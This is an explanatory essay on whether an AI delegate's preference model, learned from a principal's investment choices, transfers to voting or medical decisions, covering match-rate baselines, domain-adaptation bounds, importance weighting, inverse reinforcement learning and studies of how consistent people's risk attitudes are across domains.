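# Whether an AI delegate's learned preferences transfer between domains

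## What an AI delegate learns, and what it means for that to transfer

An AI delegate is an AI system that makes or recommends decisions on behalf of a person, called the principal, according to that person's preferences. Whatever the delegate uses to predict what the principal would choose is its preference model, which might be a set of numbers, a record of past choices, a page of instructions or an interview transcript. The data behind a preference model usually come from one part of life, such as investing. The problem of transfer is whether the same model works for another part, such as voting or medical care, or whether someone has to teach and test the delegate again.

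In political theory, a delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes as he or she thinks best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu et al., 2025) applies this distinction to language models. An AI delegate succeeds when it chooses what its principal would have chosen, even where an expert would have chosen otherwise.

An AI delegate can fail to do what its user wants even if it has no aims of its own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have refused the layover but never thought to rule it out.

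*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults on 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, found that willingness to hand a task to an AI varied substantially by area, and that people often wanted to give approval or make the final decision themselves. A delegate will probably start in areas where its principal is comfortable delegating and get requests from other areas later.

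Suppose an assistant has helped Judith, who is 61, manage her savings for three years and has recorded 200 of her choices between funds and shares. She gives up some expected return to avoid a large loss, and she has never bought shares in a tobacco company. She now wants the assistant to cast her shareholder votes on directors, executive pay and climate reporting. She also asks whether she should have a small, slow-growing thyroid tumour removed or monitored. None of the 200 choices concerned executive pay or surgery. The assistant has good evidence that Judith is cautious with money, but a cautious patient might want the tumour removed or might want to avoid surgery.

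### What the preference model consists of

The most compact form is a list of fitted weights. Each option gets a score on several considerations, and the principal's weights state how much each consideration counts:

r(option) = w₁ × φ₁(option) + w₂ × φ₂(option) + …

Here φ₁ might score safety from large losses and φ₂ expected return. Suppose Judith's weights are 2 and 1. A bond fund that scores 0.8 and 0.3 gets 1.9 in total, and a share fund that scores 0.3 and 0.9 gets 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn this difference into a prediction. It gives the probability of choosing A over B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a difference of 0.4 means Judith has about a 60% chance of choosing the bond fund. To fit the weights, a program searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

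A new person can supply little data if other people have supplied a lot. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn the scoring functions φ from many users' comparisons, then estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce uncertainty the most. With so few answers, the weights are still uncertain, and a single list of numbers doesn't show how uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) therefore represent each person by a probability distribution, which widens when the person's choices conflict.

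A language model can write several candidate answers and a program can keep the one with the highest weighted score, or developers can train the model further to raise that score. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses training to improve how a model writes summaries, with weights over 29 separate reward functions.

Developers can also paste a person's past choices into the prompt instead of estimating weights from them, and let the language model pick up whatever pattern it can. For each subject, Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 choices that person had made between pairs of lotteries and had it predict the same person's choices in 13 new pairs.

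Written principles are a third form. The same subjects wrote instructions for an agent, which averaged 239 characters. Claude's descriptions of each subject's preferences, based on the same choices, averaged 1,546. Instructions can cover matters that never came up in past choices, but only if the writer thinks of them. Judith could easily write "no tobacco" and forget to mention directors who sit on six boards.

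Interviews gather a wider range of information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They put each transcript (6,491 words on average) into a prompt with instructions for a language model to imitate that person. They identify at least two ways the model can get an answer from a transcript. Sometimes the person has already answered the question while talking about something else. Otherwise the model has to infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no workplace supervisor. Survey answers can replace the transcript. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) places a participant's answers to a European survey on health, ageing and retirement above a new question, with instructions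 to predict "how this same person would answer". A digital twin is a language model given a real person's data and instructed to answer as that person would.

### Whose preferences the delegate acts on

A preference model of Judith differs from a reward model, a standard tool for training chat assistants. Developers train a reward model on many people's comparisons of AI outputs so that it scores which output people prefer. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, but a reward model has a single scoring function r for everybody. Lee and colleagues show that this pooled model handles conflicting tastes poorly. If one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, it gives the two replies about the same score and satisfies neither user.

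In practice the two kinds of model overlap. In Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the weights are specific to one person but the scoring functions come from a crowd, so either could cause a bad prediction in a new domain. For example, the function that scores safety might be useless for a thyroid operation even if Judith's weight on safety is right.

The language model also has dispositions from training, which show when it answers without being asked to represent anyone. Fulay and colleagues measured these defaults by asking models to vote on policies without a voter profile, then asked them to vote on behalf of fictional voters. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default 63% of the time when it predicted how a voter would vote, and 83% of the time when it judged the voter's long-term interests. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment measures the default's influence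 but not how accurately the model represents real people.

A model's dispositions also affect how it interprets evidence. Ellis and Huang found that when a subject's choices and written instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Judith's votes could therefore change if her provider switched models, even if her data stayed the same. The less her data bear on a question, the more her delegate's answer depends on the model's default, so that default is especially likely to be mistaken for her opinion in a new domain.

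### Full transfer, topping up, starting again

Investing is the source domain, where the assistant learned Judith's preferences, and voting or treatment is the target domain, where it now has to use them. With full transfer, the investment model predicts her votes as well as a model learned from her votes would. With partial transfer, the investment model is a useful starting point, but the assistant needs data on some of her votes to reach the same accuracy. If the investment model adds nothing or misleads, the assistant should start again with fresh data.

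Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define a model's transfer error as its average error in a domain not used to estimate it. Transfer deterioration is that error divided by the error of the same method after re-estimation on the new domain. A ratio of 1 means that no accuracy was lost in the transfer, and the higher the ratio, the more useful it is to collect new data. Their domains were different groups of experimental subjects valuing lotteries, which are much more alike than investing and surgery, but the measure can also be used for less similar domains. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, calls the underlying property portability and distinguishes it from accuracy within a domain, since a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

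How topping up works depends on the form of the preference model. If the model is a set of fitted weights, the new estimate starts from the old values. If it is a prompt, the new choices are added to the old ones. Topping up may take little data when the problems are narrow. In the lottery experiment, predictions from two suitably chosen decisions were as accurate as predictions from the subject's written instructions. But no one can tell which of the three cases applies without seeing some of Judith's decisions in the target domain, and the answer could differ between her votes and her treatment.

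### How to measure a match

The basic measure is the match rate, the share of decisions on which the delegate and the principal make the same choice. For answers on a scale, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version, which divides the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from one. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their digital twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

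On its own such a figure is nearly uninterpretable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for the direction of a stock price and hopeless for the movement of the Earth. A delegate's match rate needs several baselines beside it:

- Guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions. On the 150 questions that Park and colleagues took from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, many of which have more than two options, it gives 35%.
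- The majority answer, the same for everyone, gives 59.3% on those questions.
- Demographics only, meaning a language model that knows facts such as age, gender and race, gives 60.4%.
- No personal data means the language model's own best guess about an unknown person. In the lottery experiment this reached 65%.

Against those figures, the 72.8% that Park and colleagues got from interviews and surveys combined is about 12 points better than demographics alone. The 74% that Ellis and Huang got from past choices is 24 points better than guessing, but only 9 points better than predicting without knowing anything about the person. The match rate also depends on the mix of questions. It was 99% on easy lottery pairs, where one option was plainly better or worth much more on average, and most of those matches have little to do with individual taste.

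Peng and colleagues built digital twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a version given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for the language model with no personal data, and 0.629 for random answers.

The upper benchmark is the test-retest ceiling, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again. The participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, so it would be odd to demand 95% from a delegate. The ceiling is only a guide, because a delegate can exceed it. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions nine times in ten, independently each time. She would agree with herself on 82% of repeated questions (0.9² + 0.1²), but a delegate that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time.

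Some researchers divide the match rate by the ceiling and report the result as relative accuracy. This inflates every method's score. Even the majority answer, which contains no information about the individual, scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a baseline first. Their measure, completeness, is a model's reduction in error over a naive rule, divided by the reduction the best possible model would achieve. With the majority answer as the naive rule and the retest figure standing in for the best possible model, completeness is 67% for interviews plus surveys and 5% for demographics.

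Delegates can also have good match rates without telling people apart. Correlation across people measures whether, on a given question, principals who answer higher have delegates that answer higher. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the order right. Across their studies, the average correlation was only about 0.20. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports a related failure, in which people who made unusual choices were mostly no more likely to get unusual choices from their personalised agents. If Judith votes against management when most shareholders vote with it, a good average match rate across principals doesn't show that her delegate will vote as she would.

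None of these measures isolates transfer. For that, the useful quantity is the share of gain retained:

share of gain retained = (cross-domain match rate − match rate with no personal data) / (same-domain match rate − match rate with no personal data)

The ratio is the gain from personal data in another domain divided by the gain from personal data in the same domain. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) makes the necessary comparison by giving a language model one person's answers on either the topic in question or a different one. Accuracy was lower with answers on the different topic. The two sets of data should be similar in size, or the ratio will also reflect the effect of having more data.

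Suppose Judith now decides 100 ballot items and 100 described treatment choices herself, and the assistant predicts each decision under several conditions. All the figures are invented.

| Basis of the prediction | Votes | Treatment choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| No personal data | 66% | 72% |
| Her investment choices (cross-domain) | 70% | 71% |
| Her other choices in the same domain | 78% | 80% |
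| Judith's own answers, repeated later | 86% | 84% |

The investment model's match rate is about the same in both domains and slightly higher for treatment, but the share of gain retained differs. For votes, it is (70 − 66) / (78 − 66), or one third, which would make the investment record worth keeping and adding to. For treatment, it is (71 − 72) / (80 − 72), or about −0.13, which means the assistant would have done slightly better without her investment record.

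The ratio has its own weaknesses. When same-domain data add only a point or two, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. The ratio also hides the size of the gain. Retaining half of a 2-point gain matters much less than retaining half of a 20-point gain, so the match rates should appear next to it. The ratio is also sensitive to chance, because with 100 decisions the standard error of a 70% match rate is about 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the whole gain from using the investment data to predict Judith's votes.

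## Why a preference model can be right in one domain and wrong in another

In the invented test, Judith's assistant predicted her treatment choices slightly worse with her investment record than with no record. At least four faults could cause this, and they need different repairs.

A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is now applied to. In a covariate shift, the cases change but the principal would judge any given case as before. Suppose each of Judith's 200 choices put less than a tenth of her savings at stake, and she then sells her house and asks the assistant to invest the proceeds. Her attitude to large losses has not changed, but none of those 200 choices risked one. If her dislike of a loss grows in proportion to its size, the weight that fits her small choices will fit the large ones too. If it grows faster, that weight is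 accurate only for small losses. A covariate shift causes errors when the new cases fall where the model was already wrong or vague.

A preference model is often vague because some considerations rose and fell together in the choices it learned from. If the riskiest funds Judith could choose from also charged the highest fees, the assistant can't tell from her choices whether she was avoiding risk or fees, and it may misjudge the first risky fund with low fees. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem in reward models, where strong correlations between features of the responses can cause severe overfitting and poor performance under distribution shift.

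In a preference shift, the principal weighs the same considerations differently in the new domain. Judith might accept a 5% chance of losing a tenth of her savings but refuse a 5% chance of permanent damage to her voice. Psychologists have found that many people's willingness to take risks differs between areas of life.

A consideration can also be missing from the source domain. No fund ever required Judith's daughter to take two weeks off work, so the record doesn't show how much Judith would mind that.

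The remaining source of error is mistaken beliefs about what the options will lead to. An assistant that overestimates how fast small thyroid tumours spread will recommend surgery too often, even if it has Judith's weights exactly right. Judith's own mistaken beliefs also distort the source data. If she bought a property fund believing she could sell it any day, her choice looks like willingness to lock up her money.

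A program can detect covariate shift without asking Judith, by comparing the old options with the new ones. It can also flag a missing consideration if the descriptions record it, such as an entry for help needed at home that appears for the treatments but not for the funds. It can't determine how much Judith cares about that entry, or flag a consideration that nobody wrote down. Medical records can correct the assistant's beliefs about tumours, but finding out what Judith believed about the property fund probably means asking her. Preference shift is the hardest to detect because the options look the same whatever weights she applies to them, so only her decisions or answers in the new domain can reveal it.

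### Two choices that go wrong

Suppose the assistant has learned from Judith's investments that she values an option at gain − 2 × risk, and this formula predicts all her fund choices. Her medical choices also involve a burden on her family, which she actually weights at −2.

| Option | Gain | Risk | Family burden | Learned score | Judith's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
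| B | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The assistant picks B and Judith picks A. The investment data could not have prevented this because every fund had a burden of 0, so burden weights of −2, 0 and −100 all fit her record equally well. The two options tie at a burden weight of −1.5, and A is better at any more negative weight.

The assistant would also be confident in its mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula converts its 3-point gap to a 95% probability that Judith prefers B, so a rule that referred only close calls to her would not refer this choice.

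Now leave burden out and suppose that risk has a weight of −4 in health instead of −2.

| Option | Gain | Risk | Learned score | Judith's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The choice changes from C to D. If Judith could also do nothing, with no gain and no risk, she would prefer that to either C or D, but the assistant would rank it last.

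In health decisions, the assistant accepts an extra point of risk if it brings at least 2 extra points of gain, while Judith requires at least 4. They therefore disagree only when the ratio of extra gain to extra risk is between 2 and 4, as it is for C, which offers 3 extra points of gain for 1 extra point of risk. If few treatment decisions fall in that range, the match rate could stay high even though Judith gives risk twice the weight the assistant does.

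A weight of −4 on risk has the same effect as a weight of −2 on a risk score twice as large. Judith's choices alone therefore can't show whether she cares more about risk in health or whether someone put surgical risk on the wrong scale. The delegate makes the same error either way, but in the second case the risk scores need correcting rather than Judith's weights.

### A limit on the error in the new domain

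Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a model can be wrong in a domain it did not learn from. In their setting every case has two possible answers, such as option A or option B. Let h be a model from some class H, for example all weighted sums of gain and risk. Let ε_S(h) be the share of source cases that h gets wrong and ε_T(h) the share of target cases. Then

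ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the source and target domains are, based on how often models in H disagree with each other. Each pair of models has a disagreement rate in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs.

The joint error λ is the combined error of the best single model for both domains:

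λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

The proof compares h with that best single model, h*. In the target domain, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

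Suppose the assistant is wrong about 10% of Judith's investments, half the divergence is 15% and the joint error is 5%. Its error on treatments is then at most 30%, so its match rate is at least 70%. If the joint error is 40%, the limit rises to 65%, which is useless because guessing is wrong only half the time. The limit is often this loose. When Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues applied it to classifying the sentiment of texts, the distance alone was well above one half, although the limit still had a similar shape to the true error.

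The theorem assumes that the cases in each domain are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that H is not too complex. For finite samples, it includes a term that shrinks as the number of cases grows, and it holds with a chosen probability. It doesn't assume that the principal judges cases the same way in both domains.

An assistant can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases using descriptions of the options. The more accurately it does this, the larger the divergence. Funds and operations are easy to distinguish if the descriptions mention share prices and anaesthetics, but may be impossible to distinguish if every option is just a pair of scores for gain and risk. Lower divergence doesn't make the transfer safe, though, because the scores may leave out something Judith cares about, which would raise λ.

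In the family-burden example, the choice of H determines whether the problem appears in λ or in the divergence. If H contains only weighted sums of gain and risk, no model in it can represent Judith's medical choices, so λ is large. If H also includes burden, then gain − 2 × risk − 2 × burden is right in both domains and λ is zero. But models with different burden weights give the same predictions about funds and often different ones about treatments, so the divergence is large. When the risk weight changes between domains, no single weight is right in both, so λ stays above zero unless H allows a separate risk weight for health. That weight can't be learned from the investment data.

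### What the options alone cannot reveal

λ includes the target error of the best joint model, and nobody can calculate an error without knowing the right answers. Unlabelled target data, meaning a list of treatment options without Judith's choices, contain no right answers. A cleverer algorithm might still seem able to infer λ from the shape of the data, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

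Two people could make the same 200 investment choices but disagree about which treatment to choose from every pair on a list. An assistant that receives identical data about both people would make identical predictions for them. Each prediction would be right for exactly one of them, so its accuracy rates for the two people would add up to 100%, and for at least one of them it would do no better than a coin toss. More investment choices or a longer list of treatments would not help.

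Similarity between domains does not guarantee that a model will transfer either. In one of their examples, source and target cases alternate along a line, so close together that the divergence between the domains is almost zero. The correct answer is "no" for every source case and "yes" for every target case. The simple models they consider answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it, and such a model can be right on every source case and wrong on nearly every target case. This technically counts as covariate shift, because no case appears in both domains and so none has a different correct answer in each.

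Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to guarantee success, even if either the divergence or the joint error (λ) is also small. It is enough for both to be small. These are worst-case results, and real people's preferences aren't designed to defeat an algorithm. We may have good reasons to expect a small λ for Judith, for instance if other people who made both kinds of decision were consistent across them. But that evidence would still require other people's decisions in the target domain.

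Some methods rule out preference shift by assumption. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume that a single true reward function applies in both domains. This lets them prove a bound without λ, which they use to justify training a reward model to represent source and target cases alike.

If Judith makes some treatment decisions herself, the assistant can learn from both these and the source data by minimising a weighted average of its errors on the two. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that the best weighting depends on the divergence between the domains and the number of cases from each. With enough treatment decisions, it is best to ignore the source data completely, because biased data can't bring the error below a certain level, however much there is.

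### Reweighting old choices

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. It gives each past case a weight that reflects how common such cases will be in the new domain:

weight = frequency in the target domain / frequency in the source domain

Suppose 80% of Judith's past choices involved small sums and 20% large ones, and that in future the proportions will be reversed. Small-sum choices get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and large-sum choices get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the model is wrong on 5% of small-sum choices and 30% of large ones, its error on her past record is 10%. Its weighted error, which equals its future error, is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%. The assistant can also train the model with these weights so that the model fits the large-sum choices more closely.

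This only works if the past record includes every kind of case that will come up. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted error equals the true target error when the source cases cover all the target cases. When some target cases lie outside the source, the weighted error is always too low, because the sum leaves out errors on any kind of case that has no past examples. For Judith's thyroid decision, each of her 200 fund choices gets a weight of zero, because no fund choice occurs among treatment decisions.

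*Mandoline* (2021) explains that when two domains barely overlap, the few source cases that resemble the target can get very high weights, which reduces the effective sample size. This is usually calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If 4 of Judith's 200 choices had a weight of 40 and the other 196 had a weight of 0.2, the effective sample size would be only about 6. In one of the paper's synthetic experiments, weighting sometimes gave a worse estimate than the unweighted source data.

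Weighting can also make a model worse when preferences shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples that differ only in the principal's answers in the target domain. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose the source cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the principal says yes up to 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again above 0.9. The model again has to use a single cut-off, with "yes" below it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of cases wrong. All the target cases lie above 0.9. If the principal still says yes there, the unweighted model gets every target case wrong, and reweighting corrects them all. If she says no there instead, the unweighted model gets every target case right, and reweighting makes it get them all wrong. The assistant sees the same data in both situations, so it can't know whether to reweight.

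Fang and colleagues propose a method for handling incomplete overlap. It splits a small set of labelled target cases into those that resemble the source data and those that don't, then uses the first group to weight the source data and adds the second directly to the training data. In a simple test, the source data covered two squares of a two-by-two grid and the target covered all four, with one labelled target point in each square. Ordinary weighting did well in one version of the test but failed completely in the other, where the new method worked. To use this method, Judith would have to make some treatment decisions, which reweighting was supposed to avoid.

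### Many reward functions fit the same choices

The assistant could instead try to infer the goals behind Judith's choices. If it knew what she ultimately wanted, it could work out what she would choose in any domain. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It describes a decision in terms of a state (the current situation), an action, and dynamics (the probabilities that each action leads to each new state). However, different reward functions can produce identical behaviour.

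Suppose surgery at one hospital leads to full recovery nine times in ten and to a lasting complication one time in ten. A reward function that assigns 10 to recovery and −10 to the complication gives surgery an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A function that assigns 8 to either outcome also gives surgery 8. If monitoring the tumour is worth 5 under both functions, both rank surgery higher, and no number of choices between surgery and monitoring at this hospital could distinguish the two functions. At a hospital where half the operations lead to the complication, the first function gives surgery an expected reward of 0 and ranks monitoring higher, while the second still gives surgery 8 and ranks it above monitoring.

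Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the dynamics change, even slightly, so that some actions have different consequences. Whatever the true reward function is, and whatever values we choose for those actions, there is a reward function that gives them those values and still fits the original behaviour perfectly. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that can depend on which outcome occurs. It applies even with unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the learning algorithm expects, so real data can only make the problem worse.

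If rewards depend only on the state and the action, that ambiguity disappears, but another remains. Reward shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves:

r′ = r + γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. The bonuses cancel along any route, so the best behaviour stays the same. But an algorithm may attach the bonus to an action instead of a state. If operations used to lead to recovery, it might learn that an operation is good in itself and keep recommending operations where they no longer lead to recovery.

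Better questions can remove much of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short sequences of events, including single steps, can determine the reward for everything that can happen in the source domain, given unlimited comparisons and errors that follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. So asking Judith to compare recovery with a complication directly would separate the two functions in the hospital example. It would still not determine the value of anything that can't happen in the source domain, such as damage to her voice, which no fund can cause.

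### When a recovered reward transfers

One way to get a transferable reward is to restrict its form. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward function alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. They make the reward depend only on the state and add a separate term to absorb any shaping. They prove that a reward recovered in this form leads to the right behaviour under any dynamics, provided that:

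- the true reward also depends only on the state
- the expert is optimal apart from a standard form of randomness
- the states are sufficiently connected, so that the algorithm can separate the value of the current state from the value of the next one.

They also prove the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130. Copying the original behaviour scored −59. Training on the true reward scored 316, so even the successful transfer earned less than half of that. The state-only assumption is also doubtful for a person like Judith, who might care about both the outcome and how she reaches it, for example whether her doctors consulted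 her.

Another approach is to observe behaviour under more than one set of dynamics. Earlier researchers had shown that two suitable environments are enough to determine the reward when the expert's behaviour is known perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this result breaks down with limited data. In the paper's example, the expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have no influence on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. Its behaviour therefore reveals almost nothing about its preference, and the exact opposite of the true reward fits that behaviour nearly perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, the reversed reward performs very badly. Similarly, an AI delegate could learn little about what Judith wants from her choices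 between two nearly identical funds.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how different the two environments are. The error after transfer to any new environment is then at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ is how far the observed behaviour falls short of optimal under the recovered reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. With the other quantities fixed, an angle of 10 degrees gives a guarantee about 66 times weaker than one of 90 degrees. From a single environment, they can only guarantee transfer to environments that closely resemble it. The proofs assume somewhat random behaviour, a chance of visiting every state, and the same true reward in every environment. The constants also tend to make the guarantee weak in practice.

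Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose where to observe the expert next. They split the error in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no source environment reveals, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it. Judith's family-burden weight is one such aspect, since 2,000 fund choices would reveal no more about it than 200 did.

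Varying the demonstration environments helped a lot in the experiments, which tested each learned reward in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The worst-case loss was about six times as high when the demonstrations came from a single environment as when they came from a diverse set of ten. In a set of random mazes, an algorithm that chose the most informative mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through all the mazes did with 100. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal with a known amount of randomness, and the experiments used only small, simple environments.

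These results all apply to cases where the outcomes of actions change but the person's reward stays the same. They can help when Judith moves to a hospital with different complication rates, but they don't cover the case where her weight on risk is −2 for savings and −4 for surgery. An algorithm that assumed a single reward and pooled her fund and treatment choices would probably estimate a weight between the two, and it would then get some of her decisions wrong in both domains.

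## How far people's own preferences hold across domains

An assistant can carry a preference from Judith's investments to her medical care only if she has a preference that applies to both. Attitude to risk is the best-studied candidate. In standard economic models, each person has a single attitude to risk for every financial decision, while many psychologists argue that the same person's choices in different areas of life have little in common.

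### Six decisions by the same employees

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied six decisions that 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer, made about their benefits in 2004. Five were about insurance: health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. The sixth was how much of their contributions to a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, to put in the safest funds. Within each decision, the options differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee took on, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest. Alcoa had just replaced its health, drug and dental plans and repriced its disability cover, which gave employees a reason to make new choices.

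People who took more risk than their colleagues in one decision tended to do so in others, and the link was stronger when the decisions were more similar. The correlation was 0.77 between the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.55 between health and drug insurance, and 0.29 between health insurance and short-term disability insurance. It was 0.07 or less between the retirement account and any kind of insurance.

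The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in each decision they could explain with an employee's other decisions, and how much with demographics such as age, gender, race, pay and time at the company.

| Decision | All five other decisions | Other decisions, leaving out the closest | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Drug insurance | 24.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
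| Dental insurance | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Short-term disability | 37.4% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Long-term disability | 36.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Retirement account | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

For every kind of insurance, the other decisions explained at least four times as much as demographics. But much of that came from one very similar decision. Without long-term disability, the share explained for short-term disability drops from 37.4% to 6.3%. For the retirement account, all five insurance decisions together explained about a tenth as much as demographics, so an employee's age and salary would have been more useful to an assistant than her whole insurance record.

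Einav and colleagues then estimated how many employees could have had the same attitude to risk across all six domains. Each choice is compatible with a range of attitudes. Someone who pays extra for full dental cover, for example, must be at least somewhat cautious. If the ranges for all six choices overlap, a single attitude could explain them all. They also allowed an adjustment for each domain, the same for every employee, in case people tended to underestimate some risks or find some decisions confusing. With the adjustments that produced the most overlap, about 30% of employees were consistent across all six domains. About 5% would have counted as consistent whatever the adjustments, because they always chose the safest option.

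Without any adjustments, fewer than 10% of employees were consistent. Adjusting only the retirement account brought the figure back up to 28%. Employees' caution relative to their colleagues was therefore more stable across domains than their absolute level of caution. An AI delegate could use other people's decisions in the new domain to learn an adjustment that applies to everyone. It would then need the principal's own record only to learn how cautious she is compared with other people.

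Some of the other 70% may have had a single attitude to risk. The model assumed that employees in the same demographic group expected the same medical costs, so someone who bought generous dental cover because she knew she needed a crown could look inconsistent.

### Separate attitudes or a general one

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, argue that attitudes to risk differ between domains. Their questionnaire, DOSPERT, covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. People rate how likely they are to do things such as co-sign a friend's car loan, cheat in an exam or try bungee jumping. The researchers gave it to 560 US students and used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to identify underlying tendencies. The correlations between these tendencies averaged 0.23. Health and safety had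 a correlation of 0.46 with ethics but only 0.002 with investment.

People who take more risks in one domain do not necessarily take more in others. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* describes a study by Hanoch and colleagues in which extreme sports enthusiasts took more recreational risks than other people, but not notably more health or financial risks. Smokers in the study took more health risks than non-smokers but did not differ from them in other domains.

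The correlation of 0.002 is weaker evidence against Judith's assistant than it looks, because the health tendency in that study mostly reflected binge drinking, smoking and not wearing a seat belt. *DOSPERT+M* points out that the questionnaire's health items cover only preventive behaviour, not medical care. A person's feelings about seat belts may therefore be a poor predictor of her feelings about surgery.

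Weber and colleagues also have an explanation for the differences. They model a person's liking for an option as

preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

where b is the person's attitude to risk as she perceives it. They argue that b is fairly stable and that what changes between domains is mostly how risky the options seem. If Weber and colleagues are right, Judith's extra caution about surgery probably comes from how dangerous it seems to her, so the assistant could keep her weight on risk and ask her how dangerous she thinks each treatment is.

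Their evidence is that perceived risks and benefits statistically account for most of the differences in what people said they would do. But the same people reported both their perceptions and their intentions in similar questionnaires, and someone who has already decided against bungee jumping may rate it as more dangerous for that reason. The researchers reply that the two sets of answers grouped differently, which suggests that people weren't just giving the same judgement twice.

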